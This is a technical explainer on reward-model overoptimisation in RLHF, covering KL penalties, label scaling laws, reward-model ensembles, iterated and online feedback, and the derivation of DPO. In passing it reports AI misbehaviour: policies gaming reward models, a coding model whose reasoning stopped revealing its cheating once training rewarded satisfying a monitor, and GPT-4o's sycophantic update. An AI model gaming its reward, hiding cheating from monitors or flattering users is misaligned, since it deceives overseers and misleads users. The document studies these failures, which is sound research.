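These experiments probably leave out part of the problem. The gold model and the proxies came from the same GPT-3 family, the labels contained no noise, and the gold model was correct by definition. But human labellers disagree and sometimes choose answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people really want as the main thing their set-up doesn't capture.

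### What a KL penalty can do

Gao and colleagues repeated a run with different KL penalty weights to test whether the penalty protects against the reward model's errors. At the same KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalised run settled at a lower KL divergence, which had much the same effect as stopping training early.

A penalty can still be a useful brake. Suppose the proxy score equals $d$, in line with the roughly linear growth in the experiments. Training then maximises $d - \lambda d^2$, which peaks at $d = 1/(2\lambda)$. On the gold curve from the example above:

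| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Run settles at | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 nats | 4.2 |
| 0.025 | 400 nats | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 nats | 1.1 |
| 0 | Never | Eventually below zero |

In this model, the penalty changes where the run stops but not how good the policy is at a given distance. The right penalty weight depends on the gold curve, which nobody sees in an ordinary run.

Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may be sensitive to other settings. It is also consistent with the tests in which Zheng and colleagues found that long runs need a KL penalty on every token. Zheng and colleagues were trying to prevent collapse, and a penalty can do that without raising the best quality available at each level of KL divergence.

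### A joint limit from labels and drift

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but did not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable improvement over the original policy grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Their model contains a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$. The original policy chooses without any information about the rewards. For any policy trained on the comparisons, however it uses them, the average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

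$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The number of labels limits how much reward the policy can gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a new prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. At best, then, the policy picks the best of the $2pM$ suitable labelled responses. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of $N$ responses is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and here $N$ is about $2pM$.

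The limit from KL has a similar explanation. Reliably picking one response out of $N$ equally likely ones costs $\log N$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a choice among about $e^K$ responses. The formal proof shows that for any $t > 0$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this bound when $M$ and $K$ are large. With $M$ comparisons, labellers can compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks the whole set. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked suitable response. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form.

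If labels are the limit, even a small rise in the bound takes many more of them. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million only doubles $\log M$, from 9.2 to 18.4, so the bound rises by a factor of about 1.4. The exact factor depends on $p$, and is about 1.65 if each response suits only 1% of prompts. The useful KL budget would rise by only about nine nats. That figure assumes a policy that uses its KL as efficiently as possible, so it isn't a sensible KL target for PPO.

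To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 pairs and the full set. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also reweighted the same responses to imitate the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty.

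A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks without label noise, and 95–96% when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy without noise, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

The data strongly support slow growth but are weaker evidence for its exact form. A curve in $\log M$ reached 0.990 on the same proxy and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range, where its square root is almost a straight line. The larger proxies supported the square root more clearly when the labels had no noise.

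The proof's least realistic assumption is probably that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, except through the chance that the same response suits several prompts. A real reward model generalises, so after training on a few rude answers that labellers rejected, it can give a low score to a rude answer to a new prompt. The proxies in the experiment must have generalised too, since the test used new prompts and new responses. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the proof's explanation of it.

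The theory also assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that comparisons are chosen in advance. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, and choosing new comparisons based on earlier results could make better use of a labelling budget. The experiment involved no human labels or RL training. Going from 300,000 comparisons to a hundred million is an extrapolation.

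### Averaging several reward models

A KL penalty charges the same for a large improvement as for an equally large move towards an overrated answer. An ensemble tries to tell these apart by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined five models by taking their average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of their variance. The last two are pessimistic, because disagreement lowers the reward. Here is an invented example:

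| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The average favours A because one model overrates it. Both pessimistic scores favour B.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some tests, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final best-of-n result over the average single reward model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. There was no overoptimisation with the pessimistic scores for up to 12,500 responses, but there was with the plain average when labels were noisy.

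With PPO, pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold reward was clearly lower. Five reward models seem to be enough, since results with four were similar.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They suspected that reward models built on one pretrained model share too many errors. To test this, they pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining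 disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 responses.

Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When 3-billion-parameter reward models were used for best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by a single model beat the supervised policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so the absolute figures are probably too high.

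Reward models in an ensemble all shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. In RL with such an ensemble, lists rose to about 50% of assistant answers, although they made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

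Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the reward models in an ensemble give usefully different scores to borderline responses, but can all err in the same direction on responses far from their training data. RL moves the policy towards those responses. Pessimism, which lowers the reward when the scores differ, then has no effect because the scores agree.

Using the lowest score also has a technical problem. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so one member may score every response to a prompt five points higher than the others do. That member would then have no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues gave all members a common zero point by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

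Ensembles also increase the memory RLHF needs. Five frozen reward models with 7 billion parameters each take 70 GB, compared with 14 GB for one, and each must score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that use less memory. Some give one shared network several output layers or several low-rank adapters, and others average the weights of several reward models into one. Sharing or averaging weights normally requires a common pretrained model, so these versions lose the diversity of separately pretrained models, which helped most in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues.

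### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping needs no extra models during training, and it doesn't have to be precise. In the worked example, a run that stops at a quarter of the ideal KL keeps 85% of the best gold reward, while one that continues to four times the ideal KL keeps 62%. If the peak is uncertain, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late.

It is hard to find a signal that falls when quality does. One option is to score the answers with a second reward model that isn't used to train the policy. Earlier researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two scores diverged as the policy changed. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap probably understated the problem.

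Their own tests support this. They evaluated policies with a reward model trained on the same preferences and with a separate language model that had not seen them. The separate model detected more cases in which further RL made answers worse. A judge that shares training data with the reward model may therefore show too late that training should stop. If every available judge overrates lists, their scores will not reveal the problem when half the answers become lists, so people have to read the current policy's answers to notice it. Their judgements can be used to retrain the reward model as well as to decide when to stop.

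## What happens when human feedback falls behind the policy?

Human judgements of a policy's answers start to go out of date as soon as training resumes. Each label remains an accurate record of which of two responses someone preferred, but both responses came from an older policy, while the reward model has to score the current policy's responses.

In the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the share of responses containing lists rose from about 8% to about half. If lists appear independently in the two responses of a pair, only about 64 of every 10,000 old pairs compare one list with another, versus about 2,500 of every 10,000 pairs from the new policy. A reward model trained on the old pairs has therefore learned very little about what makes one list better than another.

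Answers also become harder to judge as the policy improves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons of answers from a model without RL, from the same model with a reward model picking its best response (usually out of 16), and from policies trained with RL. Their final reward model was trained on all of these comparisons, but it matched only 67% of held-out labels for the RL policies' answers, compared with 70% for the answers picked by a reward model and 74% for the plain model's. It was also less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. The researchers suggest that good answers take more skill to tell apart, are rarer in the training data and have scores that are closer together.

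### How often to collect labels

Developers can label once before RL begins, label in rounds, or keep labelling throughout.

| Schedule | Source of the responses | What happens to the models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | The policy before RL | One reward model, one RL run | Labels fall further behind as RL continues |
| In rounds | The policy from the previous round | A new reward model and another RL run each round | Each round repeats the training |
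| Continuously | The current policy | Small updates to both models after each batch of labels | The reward changes during RL, and errors can build up in both models |

A team can refresh its labels only as fast as people can produce them. Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons from RL policies in about five weeks. That is some 4,400 a week, or around 1,100 conversations, since each conversation typically produced four comparisons. At the same pace, 200,000 labels would take about 45 weeks. Hiring more people would shorten that, but the team also had to find good labellers. Early in the project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, and the researchers chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations, not by the quality of their labels. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

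### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

In each round, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons with their best current policies and added them to the existing data. They trained new reward models on all the data and new policies against those reward models. RL narrows the range of answers a policy gives, which would make the next comparisons less varied. They therefore showed labellers answers from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

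Labellers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained without this data. The newer assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They compared a policy trained on 44,000 comparisons from the plain model with one trained on about 15,000 from each of the three sources, keeping the settings the same and the totals nearly equal. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

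This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. It doesn't isolate the effect of the RL policies' answers, since the mixture also contained best-of-16 answers. The labellers also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think the labellers probably got better, so the later labels may have been more reliable.

The reward model's score remained untrustworthy even with weekly rounds of feedback. As RL went on, labellers' preferences failed to match its predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this mismatch to the change in the policy's answers.

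Fresh labels also can't help much if labellers are asked the wrong question. To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked people to provoke harmful answers and then choose the more harmful of two. The data therefore contained plenty of answers to avoid but few thoughtful refusals, and more labels of the same kind would have added few more. RL pushed the policy's harmlessness scores to the top of the range the data covered, and many early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Using more helpfulness prompts in RL partly solved the problem, and the team planned to ask future labellers to choose the best response instead of the worst.

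### Four rounds with simulated labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how overoptimisation changes from one round to the next. They used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some tests. Most results come from eight random seeds.

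In the first round, the gold reward fell steeply to below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. The gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed, but gains were small after the third round and some overoptimisation remained.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
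| Labels | All rounds, the latest round, or a sample from every round | All rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward | The latest reward model, or a combination of all of them | Little difference at 70 million parameters; taking the average or lowest score worked much better at 160 million |
| Starting policy | The supervised model, the previous policy, or a blend | The supervised model was the most robust |

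Using all the labels gives the fourth reward model the advantage of training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But the policies also improved substantially when each reward model used only the latest 1,000, so fresh labels helped even without a larger dataset. That test used four seeds instead of eight. Training on 1,000 labels sampled across all rounds did slightly better still. Older labels probably remained useful because the policy restarted each time and had to pass through the kinds of answers they cover before reaching new ones.

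Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, which limits how far it can improve. But runs that continued from the previous policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking variety of the policy's answers. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, even an accurate reward model has few distinct answers to compare.

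A compromise is to start each round partway between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights:

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta^{\text{end}}_{k-1}.$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 continues from the previous policy. With intermediate values, the average gold reward rose from round to round, and rose more with the larger reward model, but blending couldn't recover the most badly overoptimised runs. Better labels in one round therefore may not repair the damage from overoptimisation in the previous one, so early stopping matters more if the policy isn't restarted.

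The rounds may also never settle on a final reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. RL generally doesn't meet this condition, and a small $\beta$, such as the 0.0001 used in their runs, makes the ideal policy especially sensitive to the reward model's scores.

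All four rounds took about 35 hours on a single A100 for each seed and method, which was practical only because the models were so small. The first reward model had learned from just 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 to do noticeably better than chance. This left later rounds a lot of room to improve, so a team that starts with a strong reward model may gain less.

### Updating after every 64 labels

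When feedback is collected in rounds, the labels are always for responses from the previous policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma and simulated the labellers with a separate reward model, which was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This simulator converted the scores of each pair of responses into a preference probability and used it to draw the label at random, so a response with a 70% chance of being preferred still lost 30% of the time.

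The experiment used 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each. The offline method gathered all its labels on responses from the original policy, then trained the reward model and the policy. The periodic method retrained both from scratch after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The online method made small updates to both after each batch.

Earlier online methods improve for a while and then "tank", as Asghari and colleagues put it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limits the damage but gives a worse policy than their method does. Their fix is a small change to the policy update. For a response $y$ compared with another response $y'$, the update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ by

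$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $P$ is the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer $y$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge". If $P$ is 70%, the signals without the nudge are +0.20 for the likely winner and −0.20 for the likely loser. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ (an invented value), they become +0.22 and −0.18.

The nudge is a constant added to every signal. It acts as a baseline, whose effect cancels on average if responses are ordinary samples from the policy. The responses here weren't, because generation used only the five most likely tokens at each step and many of the training pairs were the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. Under those conditions, a positive constant favours text that the policy already produces over tokens that it never samples. This may stop probability from shifting to bad text, but the experiment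 shows only that the nudge prevented the decline, not how.

The method also replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's own past weights. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than it limits how far the policy can eventually move from its starting point.

The largest savings came from choosing which responses to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model had 100 small networks attached to it, each with different random starting weights, which together added less than 5% to its parameters. For every pair, each network predicted the probability that people would prefer one response, and the labeller received the pair with the highest variance in these predictions. Here is an invented example:

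| Pair | Predictions | Variance | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half the networks predict 90%, half predict 10% | 0.16 | High, because it shows which half is wrong |
| B | Every network predicts 50% | 0 | Low, because the networks already agree that people are split |

The method uses disagreement between reward models to choose which pairs of responses to label, whereas Coste and colleagues used it to lower the reward. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the method rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative.

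With this choice of pairs, the online policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline policy reached with 200,000, a measured gain of more than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from labels, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than the offline method but was not competitive with the online method. The reward model probably helps because it lets the policy learn from pairs that nobody has labelled. In the online method, each batch of 64 labels supported policy updates on about 256 pairs.

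The claim that the gain reaches 1,000 times is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and projected that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. The offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. With this formula, the projected gain grows without limit whenever the online method has the larger $b$. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that its $b$ is about 2.2 times the offline value. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be only about 70.

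The measured gain still needs testing with people, because the simulator that supplied the labels also judged the final policies. The win rate therefore can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Simulated labels also arrive instantly, while 64 human labels would take about two and a half hours at the pace of Anthropic's 2022 project, even with people working around the clock. The GPUs would have to sit idle or train on older labels in the meantime. Other teams can't easily repeat the experiment, because the paper deliberately leaves out the details needed to reproduce it.

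### When the reward model supplies its own labels

Updating the two models together creates another risk. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how policies exploit their rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with shared blind spots. In their clearest example, a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. This worked well at first, but once training rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed it.

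The survey also cites Wolf and colleagues in support of this warning, but their experiment fits it less well. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds because the gold model supplied new labels that didn't depend on the reward model. Shared errors are more likely to last without such an outside source of labels.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests SAVE, a method that keeps training the reward model during RL without new human labels. An extra output on the reward model predicts the average score for each prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this prediction as good and those below it as bad, leaving out responses that score too close to it. The reward model then trains to raise the scores of the good responses and lower those of the bad ones, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

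A reward model can confirm its own mistakes this way. Suppose it overrates a list by 0.8 but scores three other answers correctly:

| Answer | True quality | Score | True position | Label from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.6 | 1.4 | Below average | Good |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | Above average | Good |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | Above average | Bad |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | Below average | Bad |

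The average quality is 0.7, but the average score is 0.9. The list therefore counts as good and raises the average, so answer C counts as bad. Training on these labels would raise the list's score further and lead the policy to write more lists.

In practice, SAVE improved the reward model slightly. These are average accuracies on six standard tests, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and, for the methods that use fresh responses, a 4-billion-parameter policy:

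| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| More training on a fixed set of preferences | 76.4% |
| Own labels, comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.1% |
| Own labels, with the average score of the sampled responses as the dividing line | 68.6% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

The gain is small, and changing how the method draws the dividing line turned it into a loss of more than seven points. Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses didn't help either. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that this forces the two scores apart even when the responses are equally good, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

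SAVE also led to a somewhat better policy. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.7% with a fixed reward model to 53.3% when the policy and reward model trained together, and to 54.2% when a new policy trained against the improved reward model. These answers were judged by a language model rather than by people.

The paper argues that RL supplies useful training data because it drives the policy towards answers that the reward model misjudges. This is plausible, but finding these errors doesn't correct them, because a reward model that confidently overrates an answer will also label it wrongly. The accuracy tests use independent labels, so the improvement on them is real. But they also use fixed responses, so they can't detect a new error that appears only in the current policy's answers.

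### An update that flattered users

Feedback from users of the current model can still make it worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI had restored the previous version for free users by April 29, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

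In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, describes an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI added that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

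A small change in the balance between two rewards can reverse which answer wins, as in this invented example:

| Answer | Main reward | User-rating reward | Total with 30% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Neither reward changes between the last two columns, so the flattering answer wins at 40% only because the main reward has less weight. Testing the ratings by themselves could show that they usually identify bad answers. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what happens when the policy maximises the total reward.

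OpenAI tested the complete update before launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because of positive results from A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users. OpenAI's account lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in such tests. Training had just begun to reward the model for good ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it had improved.

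## How does direct preference optimisation remove the reward model and the RL loop?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with a loss much like the one that trains a reward model. It needs no separate reward model, critic or rollouts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the RLHF objective by showing that a policy and its reference model together define a reward.

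### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt, RLHF maximises the policy's average net reward, $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The solution, as Ziegler and colleagues noted, is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

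The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

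Here is an invented example with three possible responses and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.0 | 28% | −0.077 |
| B | 30% | 1.1 | 38% | +0.023 |
| C | 10% | 1.2 | 34% | +0.123 |

C has the highest reward, but B remains more likely because it was three times as likely as C under the reference policy. Each number in the last column is the reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.077 here.

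$Z(x)$ is easy to calculate with three possible responses. A real language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum. RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by trial and error.

### Why the normalising term cancels

Preference pairs contain information only about differences in reward, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Their rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

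$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In the example, C is 0.2 higher than A in both the reward column and the last column, so both give a 55% probability that people prefer C to A.

DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. Each response then has an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and DPO fits these rewards to the labels with the reward model's loss:

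$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

RLHF fits a reward model to preference labels, then uses RL to search for the best policy for that reward. DPO combines these steps by training the policy directly so that its implicit reward fits the labels. Because the policy is already the best one for that implicit reward, DPO needs no separate reward model or RL loop.

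### One pair, step by step

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Suppose that after some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probabilities for one pair are:

| Response | At the start | Now | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −22 | −20 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −24 | −25 | −1 | −0.1 |

The scaled margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. At the start of training, both implicit rewards were zero, so the prediction was 50% and the loss was 0.693. The reference model gives the chosen response about 7 times the probability of the rejected one, but this ratio doesn't count towards the margin.

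A small $\beta$ lets the policy move a long way. Predicting this label with 90% confidence would require a scaled margin of 2.2, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over a few hundred tokens, that is a modest change per token. The loss depends only on the gap, so it would be just as low if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected one by 4.

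The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the last bracket raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The sigmoid is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred, so wrongly ranked pairs get larger updates. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.426, and at 90% confidence in the chosen response it would be 0.1. The factor $\beta$ scales the whole update.

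The weight matters because a log-probability can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tested unlikelihood training, a simpler method that omits the weight and just raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

### What the equivalence assumes

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but real training runs of the two methods may still produce different policies. The result is usually stated for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each response one score. Real preferences can violate this assumption. For example, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

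Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share a best policy even when Bradley-Terry doesn't describe people's preferences accurately, provided that some finite set of scores fits the data best. Both methods fit the same formula to the same labels, so they make the same mistake. The accuracy of Bradley-Terry therefore matters much more for whether the best policy reflects what people want than for whether DPO matches RLHF.

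The policy also has to be flexible enough to represent any distribution over responses. Under that condition, Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so raising one response's probability changes many others, and the network may be unable to represent the best policy. DPO and RL can then produce different policies, because DPO minimises errors on the labelled pairs while RL maximises the reward of the policy's own responses.

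Finally, the data have to cover the responses that matter. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities, but the labels compare only A and B. If the labels imply that A should be three times as likely as B, the following policies all have the same DPO loss:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for their own loss. In RLHF, the reward model would give C a score, possibly a low one, and the KL penalty would apply whenever the policy generated C. In DPO, C's probability changes only as a side effect of training on A and B.

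### What disappears and what stays

| Part of RLHF | In DPO |
|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Gone, because the policy and reference model define the reward |
| Critic | Gone, because there are no advantages to estimate |
| Generating responses during training | Gone, because the pairs are fixed |
| Reference model | Stays |
| $\beta$ | Stays, and still needs a suitable value |
| Human preference pairs | Stay |

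DPO doesn't generate responses during training, so the policy's output no longer changes the data for its next update. This also removes the phase that takes half or more of the time in most RL steps. However, DPO can't learn from unlabelled prompts, whereas PPO can generate and score responses to any prompt.

DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 126 GB by the same byte count as before, with 112 GB for the policy and 14 GB for the frozen reference model. PPO with four models of that size takes 252 GB. Like the earlier totals, these leave out activations, and DPO has to process two responses for each label.

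DPO also doesn't need to keep the reference model on the GPU during training. It uses only the model's log-probability for each response, and the responses don't change, so a program can compute these values beforehand and store two numbers per pair. This takes less than 1 MB for 100,000 pairs. Total memory then falls to 112 GB, the same as for supervised fine-tuning. PPO can't do this because it needs reference probabilities for new responses at every step.

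### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their most controlled test used GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Across 22 runs with different settings and methods, DPO had the highest true reward at every KL divergence. It also beat versions of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain that gap, so it must have come from the optimisation.

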